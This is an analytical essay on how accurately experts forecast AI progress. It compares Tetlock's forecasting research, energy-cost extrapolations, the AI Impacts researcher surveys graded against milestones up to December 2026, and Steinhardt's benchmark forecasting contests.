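The best-known study of expert forecasting is about politics and economics. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from 284 experts, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and had worked in their field for 12 years on average.

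Most questions offered three outcomes, such as a country's economy growing by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more than 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three according to how likely each seemed. WNYC Studios puts the total at more than 82,000 predictions, while *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), an essay by Tetlock and Dan Gardner in Cato Unbound, gives about 28,000. The larger figure probably counts each of the three probabilities separately.

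Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination. A person is well calibrated if the events they rate at 10% happen about 10% of the time. Good discrimination means giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. A cautious person whose forecasts stay close to the long-run averages can have excellent calibration and almost no discrimination.

The average expert did only slightly better than giving all three outcomes the same probability, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. But Collins stresses that a group of Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, a result that summaries of the book often omit. Gardner and Tetlock conclude that knowledge helps up to about the level of an attentive reader of good newspapers, after which doctorates and professorships add very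 little.

If the same is true of AI, specialists should predict its progress better than people who know almost nothing about it, but not much better than people who follow the field closely. But Tetlock's questions may make experts look worse than they are. Collins cites the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were hard and had few possible answers, so the experts had little chance to show that they knew what was absurd. A test in 2023 would have favoured AI specialists if it had asked whether a chatbot could soon run a hospital unaided, but not if it had asked only finely balanced questions.

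### One big idea or many

Tetlock found that the better expert forecasters differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their experience or whether they worked in the relevant field. He called some experts "hedgehogs" because they explained most events with one big idea and were quick to call things certain or impossible. Others, the "foxes", combined many ideas and often changed their minds. Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, who on average did worse than someone who gave every outcome the same chance.

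According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, hedgehogs forecast less accurately in their own fields than in other people's, while foxes did better in their own. One possible reason is that a hedgehog who knows a subject well can find more evidence for a favorite theory.

Tetlock's hedgehogs applied one idea to many subjects, whereas a narrow specialist, such as a researcher who spends a career on machine translation, may hold many competing ideas about one subject. His results therefore suggest that attachment to one method can harm judgement, but they are little evidence that working on one problem does.

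Tetlock also compared how far experts changed their minds after a surprise with how far their own earlier statements implied they should. Foxes moved 59% of the way and hedgehogs 19%. Suppose an AI researcher is 80% sure that larger models will stop improving, and has said that a certain result would lower this to 50%. If that result occurs, a typical fox would drop to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%. After several such surprises, the hedgehog would still be predicting that AI progress will come later than it does.

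Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, because extreme errors in opposite directions cancelled out. This favours large surveys of AI researchers over the opinions of famous ones. But Tetlock's hedgehogs held a wide range of political views. If most AI specialists are attached to the same kind of method, their errors will be in the same direction and averaging won't cancel them.

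Foxes have a weakness too. In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts to split the question of whether Canada would break up into many detailed scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158%, and 209% among foxes, who found it easy to imagine how each scenario might happen. A forecaster who lists a dozen plausible routes to AGI could overrate its chances in the same way.

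Detailed knowledge sometimes does lead to better forecasts. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), Tetlock said regional experts were the most accurate in predicting how the Iraq war would go.

### When experience produces good judgement

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) examines why experience improves some people's judgement and not others'. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick judgements were often excellent. They agreed that experience leads to good intuitive judgement only when the situation contains dependable patterns and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. People may feel just as confident when either condition is missing, so their confidence is no guide to their accuracy.

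Weather forecasters meet both conditions for short-range forecasts. They state explicit probabilities and learn within days whether they were right. According to Cato Unbound, they are among the best-calibrated professionals researchers have studied, but their forecasts beyond a week are about as good as flipping a coin. Decades of daily practice have not fixed this, but have taught them how far ahead they can forecast reliably.

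An AI researcher who plans training runs also gets quick feedback. Adding computing power and data has fairly regular effects, and the results arrive within weeks or months. A company that runs many small experiments before a large one gives its staff a lot of practice, so their judgement about the next system deserves considerable trust.

Forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead only partly meet the conditions. Forecasters do find out whether they were right, and many scores have risen fairly smoothly. But according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, with the best systems scoring close to the maximum. A forecaster therefore gets one or two chances to learn how a benchmark behaves before researchers replace it.

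Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive meet neither condition. The only feedback anyone has received on such a forecast is seeing the date pass without HLMI. According to the same publication, people with similar training who work in the same organisation and study the same data often forecast very different dates. If AI researchers learned a dependable pattern about general capability from their work, they should disagree much less.

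Armstrong and Sotala reached a similar conclusion in 2012. They drew on research into the tasks that experts do well, which tend to involve repetition, prompt feedback and problems that can be divided into smaller parts. Predicting when AI will arrive has few of these features, so they expected experts to do it poorly. They found that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates, which fits this explanation but doesn't show whose dates were right.

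They also distinguished problems that yield to steady effort from problems that need a new insight. The first kind is easier to forecast, because people can measure the progress so far. Specialists disagree about which kind AGI is, and those who think steady effort will be enough have much more reason to rely on past rates of progress.

### How trend extrapolation works

Trend extrapolation relies on past measurements rather than anyone's intuition about dates. The forecaster chooses a measure, estimates how fast it has been changing, and assumes that rate will continue. The forecaster also has to decide whether the measure grows by a steady amount or a steady percentage, and this choice can change the forecast enormously.

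For example, METR's task-length estimates rose from about 4 minutes in March 2023 to about 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every 4.7 months. If that pace holds, AI systems will be able to complete tasks of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in mid-2027.

Someone who assumed that task length grew by a steady amount would calculate a gain of about 20 minutes a month and put the same milestone in the 2060s. The measurements between the two dates show which assumption fits better. Halfway through the period, task length would have reached about six hours if it had grown by a steady amount, compared with less than an hour if it had doubled at a steady rate.

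The forecast also needs a range. Using 5 hours, the low end of METR's margin of error, moves the milestone to mid-2028, and using 66 hours, the high end, moves it to mid-2026. A careful forecaster would fit the line through all the measurements and check how far off earlier extrapolations of the same length were.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* illustrates how quickly such ranges widen. It uses solar data from 1977 to 2009 to project a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 it projects 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range is four times the bottom in 2020 and more than 27 times the bottom in 2030.

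### Experts and trends in energy costs

The closest parallel to the dispute over AI specialists is in energy, where researchers have compared experts' forecasts of technical progress with extrapolated trends. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks both kinds of forecast for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The experts had given probability ranges for future costs. The researchers produced the other forecasts with four models, using only the data available at various past dates.

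Some of the models used Moore's law, here meaning that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Others used Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. These models use no information about how a solar panel or a battery works.

The models' median forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research institute involved in the study. The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges also contained the actual cost much more often. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, so they seem to have been overconfident as well as less accurate.

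Experts and models based on past trends were both too pessimistic. For five of the six technologies, their median forecasts were higher than the actual cost. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy, markets and social pressure. If so, the five errors are closer to one surprise than to five separate ones. The forecasts also looked no more than ten years ahead, and Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

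The study supports two of the critics' three claims about specialists, at least by analogy. Energy experts expected progress to come later than it did, and another method was more accurate. The researchers did not test whether narrow work caused the error, since they did not compare experts who worked on one technology with experts who followed many.

Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) say in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past expert forecasts often find them inaccurate and seriously overconfident. One reason, the energy researcher Gambhir suggested to Quartz, is that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though solar power has achieved it. AI researchers who remember the field's past embarrassments may feel a similar pressure.

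Batteries are a more extreme case. Hoekstra and Alkemade (2025), in *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, examined a database of 1,100 expert forecasts. A line through them puts the price of a battery pack at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but the market reached that price in 2024. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the line mixes old forecasts with recent, lower ones. Experts kept revising their forecasts downward as prices fell, so they followed the trend without getting ahead of it.

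Hoekstra and Alkemade recommend using the historical curve instead, in which each doubling of production cuts the price by 28%. The curve fits past prices almost perfectly, but they drew it after seeing those prices. Meng and colleagues ran a fairer test by giving their models only the data forecasters had at the time.

### Where extrapolation fails

Battery price forecasts also depend heavily on which trend the forecaster extends. Production has been growing by about 60% a year. If that continued, a 28% price cut for each doubling would lower prices by about 20% a year, and a pack that cost $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2024 would cost about $26 in 2030. Hoekstra and Alkemade use the same 28% learning rate but assume that production growth will slow, so they forecast $91 in 2030 and $27 in 2050.

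*The structure of technological learning* finds that forecasts for equipment that makes hydrogen from water can change substantially depending on whether forecasters pool the production of all types and regions or count them separately. AI forecasters face a similar choice. They can extend the growth of computing power, of spending or of task length, and each may give a different date. Extrapolation therefore still requires judgement about which trend to extend.

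Trends also run into limits. Solar prices rose in early 2021 because the price of polysilicon, a key material, rose sharply. Hoekstra and Alkemade say that batteries can reach the price projected for 2050 only if makers switch from nickel-manganese-cobalt cells to another chemistry, such as lithium iron phosphate, although most of the developments this needs are already under way. A benchmark score cannot pass 100%. If the most expensive AI training run cost $1 billion today and the cost tripled every year, it would reach $59 trillion in ten years, about half of the world's annual output, so growth would have to slow long before then.

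An extrapolation can fail even when nobody has identified a limit. Statistical models beat every group of experts in Tetlock's study, but Gardner and Tetlock warn that such models tend to "work well until they don't". Their example is Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund that used its models to make large profits for several years before it collapsed in 1998. A model fitted to calm years contains no information about a kind of crisis that is absent from its data.

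Some forecasts have no trend to start from. CMCC notes that expert opinion is often the only source when a new technology has no cost data. The same is true of an AI ability that no system has yet shown. In 2010, nobody could have extrapolated a trend in how well AI systems write working software, because there were hardly any scores.

Energy researchers have found a way to use experts in such cases without asking them for a forecast. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, experts forecast costs badly, especially for new technologies, but reliably judge how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. In work published in 2024, Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate these two traits, then used the record of similar technologies to convert the ratings into rates of cost reduction. When they tested the method on concentrated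 solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

Forecasters could use AI specialists in a similar way. A specialist could tell them which benchmarks have leaked, whether a new system's gains came from more computing power or from a better method, and whether the supply of training data is running short. The forecasters would then use those answers to choose a trend and decide how far to extend it.

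## How the surveys of machine learning researchers compare with events

The longest record of AI specialists' forecasts comes from three surveys that the research group AI Impacts ran with academic partners in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, the team asked nearly the same questions of people who had recently published at leading machine learning conferences. Some of the dates these researchers gave have now passed, so those forecasts can be compared with events.

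### Who answered

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 authors from the previous year's NIPS and ICML, two of the field's main conferences, and 352 replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* went to about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences and drew 738 replies. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts added four more venues, paid each respondent $50, and received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses.

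| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 10% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance that all jobs can be automated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Large surveys of experts normally have low response rates, but the people who reply may differ from those who don't. Grace and colleagues checked this in 2023 by looking up random samples of both groups. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. The sample therefore leans toward academics, who often lack access to the newest systems. This lean probably has little effect on the headline date for HLMI, because the team found that most such characteristics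 had no significant link with the date a person gave.

Each forecast comes from only a fraction of a survey's respondents. In 2016 each respondent saw only four milestones, so between 24 and 52 people answered each one, and only about half of them named a year. A typical median date from 2016 therefore comes from 12 to 26 people. In 2023 about 250 people answered each question, so those figures are much steadier.

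### How wording moves the date

The survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents gave a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and others gave a date for the automation of every occupation. Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job, and the second date should be no later than the first. In 2016, however, the first group gave 2061 and the second gave 2138.

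The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and for the automation of all jobs has exceeded sixty years in all three surveys. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives a median 10% chance of HLMI within twenty years, but 0.01% for the automation of all jobs. The difference may arise because respondents answered questions about occupations first, but the survey team says it does not know the cause.

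The gap between the two groups' forecasts makes it hard to say how late the headline forecast was. If machines can do everything in 2040, the forecast from one group of specialists surveyed in 2016 will have been 21 years too late, and the forecast from the other group 98 years too late. How wrong the specialists look therefore depends on which date is quoted.

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although AI systems improved greatly. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months to October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey recruited from more conferences, but this does not explain the shift, because respondents from the original two conferences gave almost the same date as the rest. Forecasts for nearer milestones moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys,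 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year earlier.

The 2023 survey also tested the idea that slow progress on their own problems leads specialists to make forecasts that are too late. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it. At a constant pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. Extrapolating from their own area would therefore have made these respondents' forecast earlier than the 24 years the survey found when respondents were asked about HLMI directly. The 19-year figure is also far below the centuries implied by Robin Hanson's informal conversations with researchers.

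### Two gradings of the 2016 milestones

Two people have graded the 2016 milestones in detail, both using the answers of respondents who named years. In February 2023, Levermore compared the state of AI with the chances specialists had given of each milestone being feasible five and a half years after the survey. He chose that date to allow for the one-year margin in the survey's definition of "feasible". He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been reached, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and that the specialists had expected about 9.

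The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Moving every date later by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and moving every date sooner by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. Shifts by a factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 and 0.24. Levermore took this as modest support for trusting the forecasts.

The details are less favorable to the specialists. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest chance the survey had offered, so a milestone with a 10% chance at three years and 50% at ten counted as 10%. Six milestones rated 10% had happened: creating a video of a scene from a new angle, transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, explaining moves in games, and answering two kinds of difficult factual question. These six underestimates account for about 70% of the specialists' total penalty. Rounding exaggerates the error somewhat, since the original forecasts were probably a little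 above 10%.

A forecaster who knew that 10 of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each one a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. The specialists had the total about right, but distinguishing between milestones did little to improve their score. They did have some skill at it, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled the dates among the milestones at random. However, he tried only one shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

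Scott Alexander used a simpler method in Asterisk later in 2023, comparing the median forecast date for each milestone with the year it happened. Six milestones came earlier than forecast, and six had not come by their forecast dates. Five came roughly on time, and 15 were not yet due. He concluded that the specialists showed no consistent bias. But three of the five "on time" milestones came up to a year late. Counting those three as late gives nine forecasts that were too early and six that were too late.

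The two graders disagree about only one milestone, a high-school history essay good enough for high marks, which Alexander counted as met in 2023 and Levermore did not. Counting it would raise Levermore's total to 11 and worsen the specialists' score from 0.21 to 0.24. Both versions shifted by a factor of 1.5 would still score worse, at 0.29 each, so the disagreement does not change the conclusion about bias.

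The forecasts for the essay show how much a small sample and the form of a question can matter. Only 42 of the 352 experts on the panel answered the question, and only about half of those named a year. Alexander was impressed that the panel had picked exactly the right year. The other half gave the essay a 25% chance of being feasible by 2026. If he had graded their answers instead, the same survey would have been an example of specialists underestimating progress.

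### The 2022 forecasts

The 2022 respondents did far worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones had arrived earlier than forecast within about a year of the survey. Eight of the nine fell outside the range respondents had given, meaning they had put the chance of such an early arrival below 10%. The order in which they expected AI to manage the tasks also correlated only weakly, at 0.1 to 0.2, with the actual order.

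Some of the milestones in the 2022 survey had already happened when it went out. The AI program Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected a system good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Alexander dates AI's ability to group unfamiliar images and write simple Python code to 2021, but respondents expected both in 2025.

Respondents may have assumed that a question about an existing ability must mean something harder. But ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey closed, met five more milestones, according to Alexander's judges. The forecasts for those five ranged from four to ten years. Such a misreading cannot explain errors that large, because none of the five had been met when people answered.

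Still, the count was nine to nothing partly because he made it in 2023, before any of the forecasts could have proved too early. The earliest median date in the 2022 list was 2024, for beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. That date has since passed, as has the 2025 date for beating the best StarCraft players from video of the screen, and there has been no clear public demonstration of either.

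Alexander's tables also treat two milestones inconsistently. The 2016 table lists speech transcription and creating video from a new angle as met by 2022, while the 2022 table lists both as still open, with forecasts of 2027. If both milestones count as met in both tables, 11 of the 2022 forecasts were too late and two have so far been too early. This is still strong evidence that specialists in 2022 expected progress in language and coding to come later than it did, but it is weaker than 11 independent errors would be, because ChatGPT alone accounts for five of them.

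### Naming a distance instead of a date

Alexander explains the change between the two surveys with an extended version of Platt's law. Charles Platt observed that forecasters tend to put transformative AI about thirty years away, whenever they make the forecast. Alexander suggests that specialists do something similar with smaller tasks, basing their estimates on how hard a task feels. They put an easy-sounding task three years away, a moderate one five to ten, and a very hard one about fifty. In 2016 these estimates happened to match the pace of events for many milestones, but in 2022 they did not, because the moderate tasks were by then months away or already done.

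He tested this by comparing the dates from the two surveys. Respondents who expected a milestone in a particular year would give the same year both times, unless news had changed their view, while those who always expected it a fixed number of years away would give a date six years later in 2022. The median forecast moved three years later, halfway between the two. The average moved only one year later because forecasts for three milestones moved much earlier: publishable theorems by 29 years, the Putnam mathematics competition by 24 and a best-selling novel by 14.

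Part of that movement was unavoidable, because five milestones, including folding laundry and phone banking, had not happened by the dates forecast in 2016, so forecasters had to choose later dates. Excluding those five, the median shift is two years. The three large moves also show that specialists could change their minds a great deal. Their forecast for when AI would match the best Putnam entrants moved from 2051 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2022 survey.

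Forecasts for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) do not follow Platt's law. The predicted wait fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey of some 2016 respondents and some new ones. The new respondents put HLMI at 2060, which did not differ significantly from the 2016 date. At least from 2016 to 2019, the field as a whole seems to have kept predicting roughly the same year, so the predicted wait shortened as time passed.

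If Alexander is right about the smaller tasks, correcting specialists' forecasts by a fixed amount would not work, because their error would depend on how fast AI was progressing when they answered. Their forecasts would look accurate when moderate tasks took about six years, too late when progress was faster, and too early when it was slower.

### The ten-year forecasts of 2016, counted in 2026

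Half of the 2016 respondents estimated the probability that each milestone would be feasible within ten years. Those ten years ended in May and June 2026, long after Levermore and Alexander did their grading. The table below is a new count from December 2026. Under the survey's definition, a milestone is feasible if a top laboratory could build the system within a year, so anything shown publicly by December was feasible by the deadline.

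The marks for the first 11 milestones follow Alexander's grading of the 2016 survey. The other marks are new judgements, and another grader might change several of them. "Arguable" means the answer depends on how strictly a judge reads the wording. "Not shown" means there has been no clear public demonstration.

| Milestone | Chance given for 2026 | Years to an even chance, from the other half | Count, December 2026 |
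|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 70% | 3 | Met by 2023 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 65% | 10 | Met by 2023 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 50% | 4.5 | Met by 2023 |
| Make video of a scene from a new angle | 50% | 10 | Met by 2023 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 50% | 5 | Met by 2023 |
| Write simple Python algorithms | 50% | 10 | Met by 2023 |
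| Answer factual questions using the web | 50% | 5 | Met by 2023 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 50% | 10 | Met by 2023 |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 40% | 10 | Met by 2023 |
| Explain its moves in games | 30% | 10 | Met by 2023 |
| Write a high-marked school essay | 25% | 7 | Met by 2023 (Levermore disagreed) |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 50% | 7 | Met since |
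| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 30% | 10 | Met since |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 5% | 35 | Met since |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 5% | 50 | Met since |
| Imitate a given singer's new song | 60% | 10 | Arguable |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 50% | 10 | Arguable |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 50% | 10 | Arguable |
| Handle phone banking as well as staff | 40% | 6 | Arguable |
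| Compose a Top 40 song | 27.5% | 10 | Arguable |
| Recognise an object after one picture | 25% | 8 | Arguable |
| Work out the physics of a virtual world | 20% | 10 | Arguable |
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 90% | 4 | Not shown |
| Beat the best at StarCraft from video | 70% | 5 | Not shown |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 57.5% | 10 | Not shown |
| Fold laundry as fast as shop staff | 55% | 5.5 | Not shown |
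| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 40% | 5 | Not shown |
| Translate speech learned from subtitled films | 30% | 10 | Not shown |
| Play any new game like a novice in 10 minutes | 25% | 10 | Not shown |
| Translate a new language from one parallel text | 20% | 20 | Not shown |
| Beat the best at Go after equal practice | 10% | 8.5 | Not shown |
| Write a best-selling novel | 1% | 30 | Not shown |

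The chances add up to 12.9 expected milestones. At least 15 have happened, or 22 if every arguable one counts. If the milestones were independent, a total of 15 could easily be luck, while 22 would be strong evidence that the chances were too low. But the milestones depend on the same advances, so even 22 would be weaker evidence than that. This half of the respondents gave forecasts that were slightly to substantially too late.

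The half of respondents who named years expected about the right amount of progress. For 28 of the 32 milestones, their median date for an even chance was ten years away or less, and for nine of those they were already 90% confident that the milestone would be reached within ten years. Together their answers imply about 18 milestones by mid-2026, in the middle of the range of 15 to 22. The half who answered the other form of the question expected too little progress. Respondents were assigned to the two forms at random, so the difference comes from the question and not from what the two groups knew.

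Neither half of the respondents predicted well which milestones would be met. Those who gave chances for 2026 put an average of 41% on the milestones that have been met, 39% on the arguable ones and 40% on those not shown. Their Brier score is 0.29 if all the arguable milestones count as unmet and 0.33 if they all count as met. With Levermore's rounding, the other half's scores are 0.33 and 0.30 respectively. All four scores are worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would get.

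The largest errors were in mathematics. Respondents who named years gave AI an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by 2051 and of proving publishable theorems by 2066. AI systems matched the best Putnam entrants by the end of 2025, and by late 2026 they were proving results on long-standing open problems, some with computer-checked proofs. On a strict reading, the theorem milestone also requires the system to choose its own theorems, and people have usually supplied the problems. Leaving out both mathematics milestones improves the first group's score only to between 0.25 and 0.30.

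The other two milestones met after 2023 are less surprising. Language models now translate most widely spoken languages at least as well as a fluent amateur. In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half marathon in Beijing in about 50 minutes, faster than the human world record and at a pace that would also win a five-kilometre race.

Most of the overconfident forecasts concerned games and physical work. Respondents gave Angry Birds the highest chance in the survey, 90%. Robots can fold laundry, but matching the speed of a shop employee is harder. Levermore noticed the same pattern in 2023, with AI progressing faster than expected in writing and coding and more slowly in games and robotics.

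The games may be a misleading test, because laboratories used them as showpieces around 2016 and have since put most of their effort elsewhere. Nobody has seriously tried to beat people at Angry Birds, for example, so that milestone may be feasible even though no system has met it. If the five unmet game milestones are feasible, the total rises to between 20 and 27, and even the respondents who named years probably named ones that were too late. The Atari milestone was arguably met in 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard set, but both graders marked it unmet.

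### The 2023 forecasts so far

Most of the 2023 forecasts are not yet due. Respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least even odds of being feasible within ten years. The six they expected later were discovering the physical laws of a virtual world, wiring a house, replicating a machine learning paper, writing one, proving publishable theorems and solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Both mathematics tasks became feasible within about three years.

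Current coding agents can already do several of the seven tasks that were new in the 2023 survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch, and the same chance that it could train an open language model further, without help, to improve its test score. Agents can now do both, and they also find and repair security flaws in widely used software. Judges would still disagree about whether AI can write a machine learning paper fit for a leading conference, and no AI system has yet wired a house.

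The order of the forecasts was also wrong. According to Grace and colleagues, respondents expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem. AI produced publishable theorems first, and no AI novel has yet clearly met the standard. Respondents even expected AI to solve a long-unsolved problem only after HLMI arrived, although HLMI by definition includes every task a mathematician can do.

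Because forecasts that were too late show up first, these results probably make the 2023 respondents look slower than they will in the end.

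## How specialists and superforecasters did in the tournaments of 2021 to 2023

Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, two projects from 2021 to 2023 paid people for accurate forecasts of benchmark scores. One of them also gave the same questions to AI experts and superforecasters, which the surveys did not do, so the two groups' accuracy can be compared.

### Steinhardt's first contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The two most notable, according to Steinhardt (2023) in *AI forecasting two years in*, are MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested recognition of videos and of images altered to fool the system.

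Between 60 and 70 people forecast through Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy. Each benchmark had a prize fund of $5,000 spread over the four years, so the average participant stood to earn about $20 per question. Forecasters assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
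| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The best MATH score when they answered was 6.9%, and they expected it to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. AI systems nearly reached the 2025 figure in the first year. The only benchmark on which the forecasters overestimated progress used altered images.

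The timing made the MATH error look worse. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematical text, and Google published the result on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too high. Even so, the forecasters were wrong to give almost no probability to a jump of that size within the year.

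Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were unskilled or poorly paid. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range they could enter. But he had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no limit on the range. The team gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% even by then. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had predicted the MATH score on Hypermind, thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the website's limit.

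A reader of the results suggested that comparing MATH with an earlier benchmark might have helped forecasters. The best score on LAMBADA, a language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. Few people had yet tried to do well on MATH, so a low first score was little evidence of how hard it would be to raise.

### Whether researchers were further off than paid forecasters

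Second-hand accounts of the contest differ on whether machine learning researchers did worse than the paid forecasters. Both versions come from Steinhardt, who changed his mind between 2022 and 2023.

In 2022 Jacob Steinhardt wrote that the median machine learning researcher would probably have been even more wrong than the Hypermind forecasters. No researchers had recorded forecasts in advance, so he relied on indirect evidence. In 2021 he had been surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he believed that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. At least one person had also told his group, which created MATH, that the benchmark was pointless because AI systems were so far from solving the problems.

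In 2023 Steinhardt had recorded forecasts to compare. AI experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament seemed to have done better than both the superforecasters there and the people on Hypermind. Steinhardt thinks that experts who agree to register forecasts may be better than average. He thinks effort also mattered, since the tournament's experts gave numbers and had some money at stake, whereas in 2022 he had been thinking of remarks in hallways.

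The paid forecasters' error in the first year is on record, but the claim that researchers made a larger one rests on one researcher's impression. That impression may still be right about what most specialists believed in 2021. It also gives a reason to distrust casual remarks by specialists, including those that critics quote as proof that the whole field is slow to notice progress.

### The second year

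Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022. By the end of June 2023, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. He had given a 41% chance that the MATH score would be that low or lower, and a 66% chance that the MMLU score would be, so both results were well within the range he expected. The combined forecast of users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was slightly better than his.

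Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information but again missed badly on MMLU, with a median forecast of 72.5% in July 2022. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining two advances already published would give about 74.2%, and GPT-4 then scored 12 points above his figure. But Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, where their range was narrower than Steinhardt's and contained the result.

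Steinhardt published his reasoning in advance, which shows how a specialist's knowledge entered the forecast. For MATH, he listed ways to improve the score and guessed how much each would add. Better methods of choosing among several attempted answers might add 8 points or more, training on more mathematics about 5, and better prompts for step-by-step reasoning 3 to 5. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. He later estimated the actual gain at 18, with about 8 from training GPT-4 on its own step-by-step solutions that had reached the right answer and another 5 from its larger size. He had forgotten that a new model would also learn from more data.

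Here the inside view worked well one year ahead for Steinhardt, who knew which methods were available and had recently seen how wrong his forecasts could be. But this is only two questions, and the MATH result depended on a rule about training data. The same research team had a method that added about 10 more points but used data the question did not allow. If that score had counted, Steinhardt's forecast would probably have been too low instead of slightly too high.

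He ranked Metaculus and himself about level at the top, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. He could not yet score the tournament's forecasts, because it had asked about 2024 and 2030, not 2023. He judged them largely by how they compared with Metaculus's newer forecasts for 2024, so Metaculus's place above them is hard to interpret. The 2024 results soon made it possible to check directly whether the AI experts belonged above the superforecasters.

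### How the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 to forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and to find out whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would produce forecasts that both groups accepted.

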